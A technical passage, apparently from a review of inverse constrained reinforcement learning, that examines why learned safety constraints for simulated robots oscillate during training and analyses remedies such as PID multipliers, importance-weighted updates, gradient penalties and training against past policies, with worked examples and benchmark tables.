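They tested the controller on Safety Gym, a set of navigation tasks in which robots incur a cost for touching hazards. The plain multiplier overshot or oscillated in most of the environments. Adding the proportional term reduced total violations in all four environments where they compared a range of step sizes, as long as K<sub>I</sub> was below 0.1. Each result is an average over four runs. On one of the hardest tasks, the derivative term also removed the remaining overshoot.

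Kim and colleagues adopted this controller for ICRL because their method solves a constrained policy problem in every round, and plain multipliers tend to cause oscillation and constraint violations during training. They chose it over other stabilizing methods because it is relatively simple. They set the proportional constant to 0.05, the integral constant to 0.0005 and the derivative constant to 0.1, so the running sum in the integral term has very little influence in the short run.

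Their budget also changes with the constraint, and an uninformative early constraint can make it so low that the policy learns nothing. No controller solves this problem, so they add an allowance to the budget and shrink that allowance to zero over training. A PID controller would help less in the 2021 method, because the integral term can never shrink when the budget is zero.

In Kim and colleagues' tests on two Ant tasks, with three seeds each, the policies matched the expert and the learned constraints converged to the true ones. They restricted those constraints to linear functions of the robot's position or velocity, which makes the problem much easier than fitting a full network. They also started each round's policy from a copy of the expert's behaviour and gave the policy the constraint's current value as an extra input, a step they call crucial. They report no run with a plain multiplier,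 so the controller's contribution is unknown.

Elsewhere the record of PID control is mixed. In experiments with known constraints, *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID and plain multipliers, even after considerable tuning. On a simulated car task, the average safety cost was 13.7 with PID and 16.7 without, but the 99th percentile was higher with PID, at 83 compared with 64. On the Reacher robot-arm task, none of the Lagrangian methods converged. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, argue that PID multipliers still oscillate because they react late and depend heavily on their settings. With a more elaborate controller, they report 74% fewer safety violations in the best case.

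### A separate multiplier for each state

A single multiplier applies the same weight in every state, so it can make a policy too cautious in safe states and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. Some methods therefore train a multiplier network, which outputs a separate weight λ<sub>w</sub>(s) for each state s. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026) explain in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* why using such a network tends to make oscillation worse.

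The usual update raises the network's output in states where the policy's expected future cost is too high and lowers it elsewhere. But all states share the same parameters w, so raising the penalty at a hazard also raises it in safe states nearby. Once the policy learns to avoid the hazard, it collects little new data there, and updates for other states can erase the hazard's penalty even though the hazard is as dangerous as before. Replacing a single multiplier with a network therefore replaces one overshoot with many local overshoots that affect one another.

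Their remedy has two parts. The first adds a quadratic penalty on violations, with strength ρ, to the policy's objective. Let F(s) be the amount by which the expected future cost from state s exceeds a small tolerance. In a state that violates the constraint, the effective weight on the cost is then λ<sub>w</sub>(s) + ρF(s), so it rises as soon as the violation does. This is much like the proportional term, and Stooke and colleagues note that a quadratic penalty has a similar damping effect.

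The second part replaces the usual gradient step on the multiplier network with regression. The algorithm computes a target for each state,

$$\lambda_{\text{target}}(s) = \max\big(0,\; \lambda_w(s) + \rho F(s)\big),$$

and fits the network to these targets by least squares. For example, with λ<sub>w</sub>(s) = 1, ρ = 5 and F(s) = 0.2, the target is 2. A plain gradient step pushes the network in a direction without saying where it should stop, and the shared parameters distort the size of the step at each state. With a target, the pull on a state weakens as its multiplier approaches the right value. The algorithm makes five small fitting steps after every 200 policy updates, and it raises ρ by 1% at a time, up to a maximum of 5, while violations remain large.

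Zhang, Yang and colleagues compared the method with seven others on eight tasks from Safety-Gymnasium, the successor to Safety Gym, using five seeds each. Both the single multiplier and the ordinary multiplier network oscillated strongly. A PID multiplier was steadier but often earned less reward. The new method had the best overall balance of reward and cost and the narrowest confidence intervals. The paper shows these results as curves and a normalized summary plot but gives no table of effect sizes. When they restored the plain gradient step and kept the quadratic penalty, the oscillations increased, so the regression does help reduce them. Their convergence proof is weaker support, because it assumes a concave reward objective, convex constraints and a network that fits its targets exactly.

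All of these tasks have known constraints, whereas ICRL learns them with a network. The penalty on a step in ICRL is λ times the constraint network's output, so it already varies from state to state even though λ is a single number. Even with a perfectly controlled λ, the network could spread penalties to neighbouring safe states and stop penalising hazards that the policy no longer visits. If so, the argument gives at least as much reason to suspect the constraint network as the multiplier.

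### The same solver with the true constraint

If the multiplier alone caused the problem, the same training algorithm should also perform poorly with a known, fixed constraint. Liu and colleagues trained their experts with such a constraint, using PPO with a multiplier and a cost of 1 for each step in the forbidden region and 0 otherwise, and they call the performance "satisfactory". MECL, which learns the constraint, violated the true one in 40% of episodes on Half-Cheetah, 73% on Biased Pendulum and 88% on Blocked Swimmer.

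In the benchmark, BC2L, MECL and VICRL all train their policies with this solver under common settings, yet their violation rates on Half-Cheetah are 47%, 40% and 0%. The difference must come mainly from how they learn the constraint. A method can also fail without a multiplier. GACL has none, and it violated the constraint in every episode on Biased Pendulum.

These results suggest that a moving constraint is part of the cause, but they can't isolate its effect, because a learned constraint also differs from the true one in other ways. It may be wrong when training ends. It also puts a small cost on every step, so under a budget of zero the multiplier would keep climbing even if the constraint network stopped changing.

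The choice of tasks also favours the solver, because Liu and colleagues rejected some thresholds at which it did badly. In their highway driving task, they tried minimum gaps of 40 and 60 metres between cars. The policy was given the constraint but often drove off the road to keep its distance. The task may be nearly impossible at those gaps, in which case the multiplier isn't at fault. The expert recordings don't show that the solver is reliable either, because Liu and colleagues removed every trajectory with a violation. They also found that ICRL methods can outperform the solver on some easier tasks, even though the solver is given the true constraint, so its policies aren't always the best available.

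Their pseudocode raises a further doubt because it updates the multiplier with the average cost advantage rather than the total cost. The cost advantage measures how much worse an action is than the policy's usual behaviour. Its average is close to zero for any policy, however often the policy breaches the constraint, so violations would barely affect the multiplier in an implementation that followed the pseudocode literally. The version for grid worlds uses total costs, and the released code for the robot tasks may too.

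A multiplier that reacts late also copes best with a fixed constraint, because it has time to catch up. The multiplier and the moving constraint could therefore each be harmless alone but cause oscillation together. Freezing the constraint network, as suggested earlier, would help to separate their effects, especially if one new policy were then trained from scratch with a plain multiplier and another with PID. If only the PID version trained stably, the multiplier would be the problem. Anwar and colleagues' transfer experiment comes closest to this test, because new robots trained successfully under a frozen constraint, but that constraint came from a task where the alternating training had already worked.

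## The view that the constraint network changes too fast

If the changing constraint is part of the problem, another remedy is to make the constraint network change more slowly. After a large update, the trajectories recorded from the policy no longer fit the new constraint, so the next update relies on outdated data. Anwar and colleagues tried to limit how much the network could change within a round. Other methods update the network in smaller steps or train the policy for longer between updates. A technique from adversarial training limits how sharply a network's output can differ between similar states.

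### Importance weights

Policy training takes most of the time in a round, so Anwar and colleagues update the constraint network several times on trajectories from one policy. That policy is out of date after the first update. They correct for this with importance weights, which weight each old trajectory by how much more or less likely the new constraint makes it.

Write θ̄ for the network's parameters when the policy trained, and θ for the current ones. In the maximum-entropy model the reward term is the same under both, so it cancels:

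$$\frac{\pi_\theta(\tau)}{\pi_{\bar\theta}(\tau)} = \frac{\omega(\tau)}{\bar\omega}, \qquad \omega(\tau) = \prod_t \omega(s_t, a_t), \qquad \omega(s,a) = \frac{\zeta_\theta(s,a)}{\zeta_{\bar\theta}(s,a)} .$$

Here ω̄ is the average of ω(τ) over the old policy's trajectories. It equals the ratio of the new normalizing constant Z to the old one.

Because these weights are products over time steps, they become very large on long episodes. If an update raises the score of every step in a trajectory by 1%, for example from 0.900 to 0.909, the trajectory's weight after 1,000 steps is 1.01<sup>1000</sup>, or about 21,000. If the other nine trajectories in a batch of ten keep a weight of 1, this one receives 99.96% of the total weight, and the batch provides little more information than a single sample.

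Anwar and colleagues avoid the explosion by giving each step only its own ratio, which is 1.01 in this example. The gradient becomes

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} \approx \big\langle g(\tau) \big\rangle_{\text{expert}} - \Big\langle \sum_t \omega(s_t,a_t)\, \nabla_\theta \log \zeta_\theta(s_t,a_t) \Big\rangle_{\pi_{\bar\theta}} .$$

The derivation by Anwar and colleagues needs two approximations. It treats the weight of one step as independent of the weights in the rest of the trajectory, although a robot's successive positions are closely related. It also assumes that the old and new normalizing constants are nearly equal, which they justify with their early-stopping rule.

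The per-step weights are stable but can be badly wrong. Suppose a Half-Cheetah trajectory spends 500 steps beyond −3, and the network lowers the scores of those steps from 0.9 to 0.8. The trajectory's full weight, relative to one that stays inside the boundary, falls to about 10<sup>−26</sup>, so the noisily rational agent would almost never produce it. But the per-step weights fall only to 0.89, so the next update lowers the same scores almost as strongly as before, even though this behaviour should have disappeared from the data.

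Weighting also can't supply behaviour that the old policy never showed, such as a second shortcut that the new constraint makes attractive. This problem is worse for a policy trained without an entropy bonus, as in the 2021 experiments, because a small change in the scores can move all its episodes to a different route.

### Early stopping

To keep the old samples relevant, Anwar and colleagues end the network phase when the old and new policies differ too much. They measure the difference by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence D(p‖q), the average of log(p/q) over samples from p. It is zero when the two distributions are identical and can't be negative. They bound it in both directions:

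$$D(\pi_{\bar\theta} \,\|\, \pi_\theta) \le 2 \log \bar\omega, \qquad D(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\bar\theta}) \le \frac{\big\langle (\omega(\tau) - \bar\omega) \log \omega(\tau) \big\rangle_{\pi_{\bar\theta}}}{\bar\omega} .$$

The phase ends as soon as the first expression reaches 10 or the second reaches 2.5.

The second bound is correct, but the first can't be right as printed, because its right-hand side can be negative. Suppose the old policy takes two routes equally often and the network halves the score of one. Then ω̄ is 0.75 and the bound is −0.58, while the true divergence is 0.06. The paper's appendix derives this bound with the ratio ω inverted. In that form it holds when all scores fall, but it can fail when they rise. The exact divergence is log ω̄ minus the average of log ω(τ), which can be computed from the same samples. The released code may differ from both printed versions.

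The second check is strict on long episodes. If log ω(τ) is roughly normally distributed across trajectories, the bound equals its variance, so the limit of 2.5 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 1.6. Spread over 1,000 steps, that is a difference of only 0.16% per step.

But this check responds only to differences between trajectories. If an update lowers every score by 1%, the product of scores along every 1,000-step trajectory shrinks by the same factor, and the second bound stays at zero even though the normalizing constant falls to 0.00004 of its old value. The network could therefore drift towards forbidding everything. The first check, in its upside-down form, would stop this because its value would be about 20. The form printed in the main text would stop only a uniform rise.

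Anwar and colleagues tested both safeguards in an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what they contribute. They trained agents on Half-Cheetah with both safeguards, with each one alone and with neither, and varied the number of network updates per round. They conclude from the reward and per-step violations, averaged over five seeds, that both safeguards are important to the method's success. They show the results as curves, without effect sizes.

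This is evidence for the safeguards on one robot, using the complete method's settings. A version without them might have done better with a lower learning rate. The ablation also doesn't show that making several updates per round is a good idea. With a single update, neither safeguard would be needed, because all the importance weights equal 1 and there are no later updates to stop.

The two limits may not suit other tasks either. In *Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, Baert, Mazzaglia and colleagues ran the 2021 method as a baseline on eight tasks, with episodes of 100 to 1,000 steps, and kept the limits at 10 and 2.5 for all of them. Because the divergence accumulates over a trajectory, the same limit allows much larger changes per step in a short episode than in a long one.

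### Slower updates and a smoother policy

Another approach, called separation of time scales, is to update the constraint network so slowly that the policy has always nearly adapted to it. The convergence proof for the multiplier, described earlier, also uses this separation, with the multiplier updated most slowly. In ICRL, the constraint network would have to be updated even more slowly than the multiplier.

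The shortcut example shows when this works. There, the policy was a perfect optimizer that switched routes at w = 1. Now let it respond gradually:

$$p = \frac{1}{1 + e^{(w-1)/T}}, \qquad w \leftarrow w + \eta\,(p - 0.2).$$

The temperature T sets the policy's randomness and equals 1/β in the maximum-entropy model. The penalty is in balance when p = 0.2, which happens at w = 1 + 1.39T. Close to that point, p falls by 0.16/T for each unit by which w rises. Each round therefore multiplies the distance from the balance point by

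$$1 - \frac{0.16\,\eta}{T},$$

and the distance shrinks only if this factor lies between −1 and 1. The step size η must be below 12.5T.

With T = 0.001, the limit is 0.0125. At the original step size of 0.1, the factor is −15, and the penalty keeps oscillating much as it did with the perfect optimizer. At 0.01, the factor is −0.6. The penalty still overshoots, but by 40% less each time, and it settles at about 1.001, where the policy takes the shortcut in 20% of episodes.

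If T is zero, no step size is small enough to stop the five-round cycle. A step of 0.01 makes the range of w ten times narrower, but the cycle continues. Slower updates can stop the violation rate from jumping only if the policy's behaviour changes gradually with the penalty. General convergence theorems for separated time scales likewise assume that the fast variable's resting point varies smoothly with the slow variable.

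Baert and colleagues base their method on such a theorem. Their cost is a weighted sum of features, c(s, a) = w · φ(s, a), and each weight rises when its feature is more common in the policy's trajectories than in the expert's. With a single feature that marks the shortcut, this is the example above without the sparsity term. The policy maximizes reward minus cost plus an entropy bonus, so it changes smoothly with the weights. Their theorem states that the policy and the weights converge to a local optimum if the policy learns on the faster time scale. They refer to Borkar's textbook on stochastic approximation for the proof. They also argue that the optimization over the weights is convex, so the local optimum is a global one.

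The convergence claim covers the tabular case, with finitely many states and actions, and the convexity argument needs fixed features. For the robot tasks, Baert and colleagues replace the fixed features with a neural network and train it together with the weights, which generally removes the convexity. The policy phase has a fixed length and is not guaranteed to reach the best response. They acknowledge that the learned policies may not consistently satisfy the learned constraints.

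In practice, the learning rates of ICRL methods don't follow the order that the theory suggests:

| Method and task | Policy's learning rate | Constraint network's learning rate | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anwar and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | 0.0003 | 0.01 | 33 |
| Anwar and colleagues, Ant | 0.00003 | 0.01 | 333 |
| Kim and colleagues, Ant with a speed limit | 0.0003 | 0.05 | 167 |
| Baert and colleagues, Half-Cheetah | 0.00003 | 0.0003 | 10 |
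| Baert and colleagues, Walker | 0.0003 | 0.0003 | 1 |

In all five cases, the constraint network takes steps at least as large as the policy's, so any separation in speed must come from the number of updates. On Half-Cheetah, Baert and colleagues train the policy for 200,000 environment steps per round, which means up to 31,000 gradient steps under their settings. If the constraint network then changes only a little, it is slow by comparison, despite its higher learning rate.

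Kim and colleagues also train the policy for 200,000 environment steps per round on the speed-limit task, and for a million on the position task. They then make 250 constraint updates at a learning rate of 0.05, which can change a linear constraint a lot in a single round, but their training still converged. Small changes between rounds are therefore not always necessary, at least for simple constraints and with the PID controller and other aids they used.

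Baert and colleagues also multiply the feature network's learning rate by 0.9 after every round on most tasks. The rate falls below 5% of its starting value by the last of the 30 rounds on Half-Cheetah. On Biased Pendulum, which has 200 rounds, it falls below 1% after about 45, so the features barely change for most of training. The weights on those features keep a constant learning rate.

This schedule can make the curves flatten even if the constraint is wrong. Theorems on stochastic approximation usually require step sizes that shrink but still add up to infinity, so that the algorithm can correct an error of any size. Steps that shrink by 10% per round add up to only ten times the first step. In the shortcut example with a first step size of 0.1, the penalty would stop at 0.8 and never reach 1, so the policy would keep taking the shortcut forever. The low violations that Baert and colleagues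 report on several robots suggest that their network moved far enough in those experiments.

Baert and colleagues don't vary the length of the policy phase or the decay, so their experiments don't directly test the separation of time scales. They do vary the entropy weight, which plays the role of T. On Swimmer, with ten seeds, the policy violated the constraint on 33% of time steps at the lowest weight, 0.00001, and on 0.2% at 0.0001. The figure rose to 11–12% at the two higher weights. Biased Pendulum showed a weaker version of this pattern, with 22% at the lowest weight, 11% at the next and 17% at the highest. A little randomness helped on these tasks, as the shortcut calculation would predict, but more of it made the policy worse. Baert and colleagues attribute the poor results at the lowest weight to overfitting on the expert's trajectories, so the improvement may be unrelated to oscillation.

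How the constraint network is initialized may matter as well as how fast it changes. Before the first round, Baert and colleagues train a policy without any cost, then pre-train the feature network to compress and reconstruct the states and actions of both that policy and the expert. Without this pre-training, violations rose from 0.2% to 22% of time steps on Swimmer and from 11% to 23% on Biased Pendulum. The other three robots had no violations with or without it. Pre-training may help because good initial features leave less of the network to change later, but Baert and colleagues didn't measure how much it changed.

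### Gradient penalties

Another way to limit changes to the constraint network comes from generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, a generator produces artificial data, such as images, while a second network, the discriminator, learns to tell them from real data. Adversarial imitation learning replaces the generator with a policy and the real data with expert demonstrations. The constraint network in ICRL resembles this discriminator, but the ICRL policy also has a known reward, whereas an imitation policy typically has none and learns only from the discriminator's output.

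A discriminator that separates the two sources too well can make the policy's training harder. If it gives nearly the same verdict on everything the policy does, small improvements go unrewarded. A gradient penalty discourages this by limiting how steeply the output D can change with the input:

$$P = \kappa \,\big( \lVert \nabla_{\hat x} D(\hat x) \rVert_2 - k \big)^2, \qquad \hat x = \varepsilon x_E + (1-\varepsilon)\, x_\pi .$$

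The training algorithm picks a step x<sub>E</sub> from the expert and a step x<sub>π</sub> from the policy, and mixes them in a random proportion ε between 0 and 1. It then measures the slope of D at this intermediate point. The penalty grows with any slope if k = 0, and as the slope moves away from 1 if k = 1. The constant κ sets the penalty's strength. *Improved Training of Wasserstein GANs* (Gulrajani et al., 2017) introduced this penalty for GANs.

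Orsini, Raichuk and colleagues (2021) ran the largest test of this idea in imitation learning, in *What Matters for Adversarial Imitation Learning?* They trained more than 500,000 agents on ten tasks, with random combinations of dozens of settings. They measured the average return over the course of training and compared options, such as types of penalty, by its 95th percentile across combinations. This estimates how well each option can perform after modest tuning of the other settings.

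The gradient penalty helped, but only about as much as dropout and weight decay, two standard methods from supervised learning that don't target the network's slope directly. Spectral normalization, which rescales each layer's weights to limit the slope of the whole network, did best overall, slightly ahead of all three. On the four easiest tasks, which included Half-Cheetah, Walker and Ant, these methods improved the results at most slightly. They mattered on a simulated humanoid and on tasks with a robotic hand, and more with human demonstrations than with demonstrations from a trained policy. An earlier paper had called the gradient penalty necessary for one family of imitation algorithms, but it had used only one configuration. Orsini and colleagues got excellent results on four of that paper's five tasks without any explicit restraint on the network, and they left out the fifth as too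 simple.

Orsini and colleagues also found the best available evidence for slow updates. Without regularization, the discriminator worked best at a learning rate of 0.000001, which is 100 to 300 times lower than the best rate for the policy. Even lower rates brought no gain. Discriminators with a gradient penalty or spectral normalization were much less sensitive to the learning rate. Orsini and colleagues suspect that a very low rate restrains a discriminator that has no other regularization. If so, a method that already uses one of these regularizers may gain little from slower updates, and vice versa. However, on the robotic-hand tasks, doubling the number of discriminator updates slightly improved results.

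It is unclear how much of this applies to ICRL. Orsini and colleagues switch between updating the discriminator and the policy every few steps, so the learning rate largely determines which one changes faster. ICRL methods run long policy phases, which already slow the network's changes. Also, in imitation learning the discriminator can be discarded once the policy is good, whereas in ICRL the constraint network is the result. Restraining the network in a way that improves the policy could make the constraint less accurate, and average returns wouldn't show this. A high 95th percentile is also weak evidence of how much runs with the same settings vary between seeds.

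The papers by Anwar, Kim, Baert and their colleagues list no gradient penalty among their methods or settings, so their results are no evidence for or against using one in ICRL. Kim and colleagues use a simpler technique, applying a logarithm to the constraint's raw value. They call this important for stable training but report no comparison without it.

There is also reason to expect slope limits to help less than slower updates, because a gradient penalty limits how much the output differs between states at one moment, but not how much the output for one state changes from round to round. The shortcut example cycles even though it has a single penalty and therefore no slope. A gradient penalty is more likely to help with networks that memorize the expert's exact states or give arbitrary scores to states between the expert's and the policy's.

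### Slow learning and blurred boundaries

Every restraint on the network slows training. Starting from zero, the penalty in the shortcut example passes 1 after 13 rounds with a step size of 0.1, but after about 125 rounds with 0.01. Each round includes a full policy phase, so at 200,000 environment steps per phase, the total rises from 2.6 million steps to 25 million. If training stopped after 30 rounds, the run with the smaller step size would have a penalty of 0.24 and a violation rate of 100%, and its flat curves would look like those of a run that had converged.

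A limit on the slope also blurs the boundary. Orsini and colleagues apply the penalty to the network's output before the final squashing function, which turns any number into a score between 0 and 1. If the penalty keeps the slope there at 1 or less, the transition from a score of 0.9 to 0.1 must be at least 4.4 units wide, because that output has to change by about 4.4. On Half-Cheetah, with the midpoint at −3, the transition would stretch from about −0.8 to −5.2. Across the 0.005-unit strip that matters on Biased Pendulum, a score of 0.5 could change by only about 0.001.

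Rescaling the inputs changes these numbers. If the pendulum's position has a standard deviation of 0.01 and the algorithm divides the position by that value, the strip becomes half a unit wide, and the score can rise from 0.5 to about 0.62 across it. The same penalty can therefore be mild or severe depending on how the code normalizes the robot's state. Orsini and colleagues found a strong interaction between regularization and input normalization in some environments, including Ant.

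Some blur on the safe side of the boundary can be useful as a stopping margin. But with a budget of zero, the rising multiplier pushes the policy away from the boundary more and more strongly, even where the expert went close to it.

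## The view that the constraint should be trained against past policies

Even a constraint network that changes slowly can forget which behaviour it ruled out in earlier rounds. This can happen when each round trains it only against the newest policy, because the training data no longer contain that behaviour. The network may then allow the behaviour again, and the policy returns to it. The remedy is to keep the old policies, or recordings of their behaviour, and train the constraint against all of them.

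Suppose a task has two shortcuts that the expert avoids, where A gives 2 more reward than the permitted route and B gives 1 more, and each round fits a new network that forbids only what the current policy does and the expert doesn't. The first policy takes A, so the network forbids A. The next policy takes B. Its recordings don't contain A, so the new network forbids only B, and the policy returns to A and keeps alternating between the two indefinitely. If the data include both policies, the network forbids both shortcuts and the third policy takes the permitted route.

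Most ICRL methods keep the network's parameters from one round to the next, so they forget more gradually. The mechanism is easy to see for a network that learns, with a squared error, to output 1 on the policy's steps and −1 on the expert's. If a step makes up a share a of the policy's data and a share b of the expert's, the best output for it is

$$\frac{a-b}{a+b}.$$

For a shortcut that the expert never takes, this value is 1 for any a above zero, so one old policy among many can keep the shortcut forbidden. If a is also zero, the data don't determine the output, which then depends on updates for other steps because they share the same parameters.

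### Weighting old policies by their difference from the expert

In *Learning Soft Constraints From Constrained Expert Demonstrations*, Gaurav and colleagues start from an idealized algorithm that adds each new policy to a growing set Π. It then chooses the constraint that solves

$$\max_c \min_{\pi \in \Pi} J(\pi, c) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J(\pi_E, c) \le \alpha .$$

Training against past policies makes the lowest constraint value among them as high as possible while keeping the expert's value within the budget α. If that lowest value exceeds α, every past policy violates the constraint, so the next policy must differ from all of them.

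The procedure provably ends with a policy equivalent to the expert's, assuming that no other policy earns the same reward as the expert's. The expert always satisfies the current constraint, so an exact solver never returns a policy that earns less than the expert. Some constraint always excludes every past policy that earned more, because the cost can be made proportional to the reward and scaled so that the expert's total is exactly the limit α. With a finite number of policies, the algorithm must eventually reach one that earns the same as the expert.

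The finiteness assumption rests on the limited precision of computer numbers, but that limit matters little in practice. The 4,096 weights between two hidden layers of 64 units, at 32 bits each, already allow 2<sup>131,072</sup> settings, while the experiments run for at most ten rounds. The proof also guarantees only a matching policy, not a correct constraint. For example, a cost proportional to the reward excludes the past policies but gives no information about where the forbidden region is.

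*Techniques to learn constraints from demonstrations* (Gaurav, 2025) extends the result to constraints that must hold with a given probability. The proof relies on a cost that puts every trajectory slightly over the budget, including the expert's. But the problem requires the expert's trajectories to stay within the budget, so the proof fails as printed.

Gaurav and colleagues acknowledge that their practical algorithm loses the guarantee. The max-min problem is hard to solve, so they instead maximize the average cost of a mixture of the past policies. The two objectives can select different constraints. Suppose the budget is 1, and two past policies have costs of 10 and 0.5 under one constraint but both have a cost of 2 under another. With equal weights, maximizing the average selects the first constraint, even though it still allows the policy with a cost of 0.5.

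The weights in the mixture depend on how much each policy differs from the expert:

1. Before the first round, the algorithm fits a normalizing flow, a neural network that estimates probability densities, to the expert's steps. It records the mean and standard deviation of their negative log-probability.
2. A step counts as unlike the expert's if its negative log-probability is more than one standard deviation above that mean. A trajectory's dissimilarity is the share of such steps.
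3. The algorithm draws 50 trajectories from the stored policies, choosing each policy with a probability proportional to its average dissimilarity.
4. When it averages the cost over these trajectories, it weights each one by its dissimilarity again.

For example, three policies with dissimilarities of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.1 supply about 60%, 33% and 7% of the trajectories. If all trajectories of a policy are equally dissimilar, the second weighting changes these shares to about 76%, 23% and 1%. The aim is to avoid raising the cost of behaviour that the learner shares with the expert. The cut-off is imperfect, since about 16% of the expert's steps would count as dissimilar if their log-probabilities followed a normal distribution.

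The only direct test of the mixture is the ablation mentioned earlier, in which training against the newest policy alone became prone to divergence and cycles on a 7-by-7 grid. That variant also dropped the weighting, but a variant that mixed the policies with equal weights didn't have the same trouble, so the old policies seem to have prevented it on that grid. The weighting sped up convergence on a second grid and one cart-pole task, though Gaurav and colleagues call the improvement minor. They didn't run this ablation on the robots, and the 2025 thesis repeats the same four small tasks.

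### A constraint update with no regret

Kim and colleagues treat the constraint update as one side of a repeated game. In round i it commits to a constraint c<sub>i</sub>, policy training answers with π<sub>i</sub>, and the constraint scores

$$\ell_i(c_i) = \frac{1}{T}\big(J(\pi_i, c_i) - J(\pi_E, c_i)\big),$$

where T is the number of steps in an episode. The average regret after N rounds is the gap between these scores and those of the best single constraint in hindsight:

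$$\bar\varepsilon = \frac{1}{N} \max_{c} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(c) - \frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(c_i).$$

An update rule has no regret if this gap shrinks to zero as N grows, whatever the policies do. One such rule is follow-the-regularized-leader (FTRL), which picks the constraint that would have scored best against all past policies, minus a penalty R that discourages extreme choices:

$$c_{i+1} = \arg\max_{c} \; \sum_{j=1}^{i} \ell_j(c) - R(c).$$

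Their Theorem 3.1 states that at least one constraint among c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>N</sub> leads to a policy π with

$$J(\pi, c^*) - J(\pi_E, c^*) \le \bar\varepsilon\, T \quad \text{and} \quad J(\pi, r) \ge J(\pi_E, r),$$

where c* is the true constraint. The policy earns at least as much as the expert and breaks the true constraint at most slightly more. The theorem requires a convex and compact set of candidate constraints that contains c*, and an inner solver that finds the best policy under each constraint exactly. The expert has to be safe but doesn't have to be optimal.

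The reward part of the proof is short. The budget in each round is the expert's own cost, so the expert's policy is always a permitted choice and the solver can't do worse. For the safety part, the best constraint in hindsight scores at least as well as c*, so c* can beat the sequence c<sub>1</sub>, …, c<sub>N</sub> by at most ε̄ per round on average. Each policy stays within its budget, so no c<sub>i</sub> scores above zero. Together these give

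$$\frac{1}{N} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big( J(\pi_i, c^*) - J(\pi_E, c^*) \big) \le \bar\varepsilon\, T .$$

If the average excess cost is no more than ε̄T, at least one policy's excess must be too. (The printed proof has the two terms in this line the wrong way round, but the corresponding line for several tasks is correct.)

The theorem's guarantee is limited because the good constraint can come from any round, including an early one. The five-round cycle in the shortcut example satisfies the theorem, since four of its five policies never violate the constraint, but a run that stops in the wrong round ends with a policy that always does. The bound also applies only to total cost. With episodes of 1,000 steps and an average regret of 0.01, the policy may spend ten more steps per episode in the forbidden region than the expert, so it could still violate the constraint in every episode.

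For this reason the algorithm returns the constraint that does best on validation data instead of the one from the last round. Kim and colleagues don't specify how they score the constraints. The score can't use the true constraint, and held-out expert recordings aren't enough, because a constraint that allows everything fits them perfectly. One option that follows from their setup is to train a new constraint for each round, to separate that round's policy from held-out expert data. If no candidate constraint penalizes the policy more than the expert, then c* doesn't either, since it is one of the candidates. But if the new constraint is a large neural network, this test could reject a good policy because of a harmless difference in gait. The published results don't show how well selection works, because the tables compare fixed rounds and the maze pictures come from the last round's network.

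### What averaging does to the shortcut example

In the shortcut example, FTRL would choose the penalty w from the whole history of p, the share of episodes in which each policy took the shortcut. Suppose each round refits w to the average of all past values, p̄, by maximizing w(p̄ − 0.2) − w²/20. The solution is

$$w = 10\,(\bar p - 0.2).$$

The first policy takes the shortcut, so p̄ is 1 and w jumps to 8. The next three policies avoid it, and w falls to 3, then 1.33, then 0.5. The fifth policy takes the shortcut again, and w rises to 2. Later policies change p̄ less. Around round 100, w rises by about 0.07 when the policy takes the shortcut and falls by about 0.03 when it doesn't. Around round 1,000, these steps are a tenth as large. Over time, w approaches 1 and p̄ approaches 0.3.

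However long training runs, the newest policy still switches completely whenever w crosses 1, so it takes the shortcut in about three of every ten rounds. Only the mixture of all past policies is stable, and it violates the constraint in 30% of episodes. Replacing the factor of 10 with 100 would lower this to 21%, close to the 20% set by the sparsity term, but the penalty would start at 80 and its later swings would be roughly ten times larger.

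The stored policies aren't what makes w settle. Suppose the algorithm adds up the past scores instead of averaging them, and subtracts a fixed quadratic penalty w²/(2η). The best choice is then

$$w_{i+1} = \eta \sum_{j=1}^{i} (p_j - 0.2) = w_i + \eta\,(p_i - 0.2),$$

which is the ordinary gradient step. With η = 0.1, the full history reproduces the original five-round cycle exactly. The current w already summarizes every past policy, so storing them adds nothing. In the averaged version, the scores stay the same size relative to the penalty, which makes the steps shrink in proportion to 1/n after n rounds. These steps still add up to infinity, unlike the 10% decay per round that Baert and colleagues used, so the penalty can't get stuck far from its balance point.

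FTRL as Kim and colleagues write it uses the sum, and they leave the form of R open. The standard no-regret result needs a penalty that grows stronger with the planned number of rounds. With the fixed penalty, the scores in one five-round cycle add up to

$$0.98 \times 0.8 - (1.06 + 1.04 + 1.02 + 1.00) \times 0.2 = -0.04,$$

while any constant w would have scored zero. The average regret is therefore 0.008 per round, and it stays there. This is small enough to look like success, even though the violation rate jumps between 0% and 100%.

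The case for training against old policies is stronger with a neural network than with a single number. A network has no running total for each state, and the data for a shortcut can disappear completely, as in the example with A and B. Recordings of old policies preserve information that the parameters may lose. Shrinking the step size addresses a different problem, the overshoot around a balance point, and would work without stored policies.

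### Results on robots

Gaurav and colleagues tested their method on Ant and Half-Cheetah with five seeds and moved the boundary from −3 to −1, which makes the tasks harder. The constraint network received only the robot's coordinate along the constrained axis, so it had to learn a single threshold. As reported earlier, the learned constraints were much more accurate than those of the 2021 method. The errors of the baseline similar to GACL fell between those of the two methods, at 0.17 ± 0.04 on Ant and 0.20 ± 0.03 on Half-Cheetah.

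They also measured how far the learner's visits to states and actions were from the expert's, using the Wasserstein distance, which is the least total movement that turns one distribution into the other. Lower is better, and values aren't comparable between tasks:

| Task | Gaurav and colleagues | 2021 method | Baseline similar to GACL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid A | 0.36 ± 0.10 | 1.73 ± 0.47 | 1.76 ± 0.25 |
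| Grid B | 1.26 ± 0.62 | 2.15 ± 0.92 | 1.29 ± 0.07 |
| Cart-pole, moving right | 1.63 ± 0.89 | 12.32 ± 0.48 | 1.80 ± 0.24 |
| Cart-pole, staying near the middle | 3.04 ± 1.93 | 13.21 ± 1.81 | 7.23 ± 3.88 |
| Ant | 6.84 ± 1.29 | 9.50 ± 2.84 | 8.02 ± 2.84 |
| Half-Cheetah | 10.16 ± 7.49 | 7.50 ± 4.97 | 14.38 ± 2.36 |

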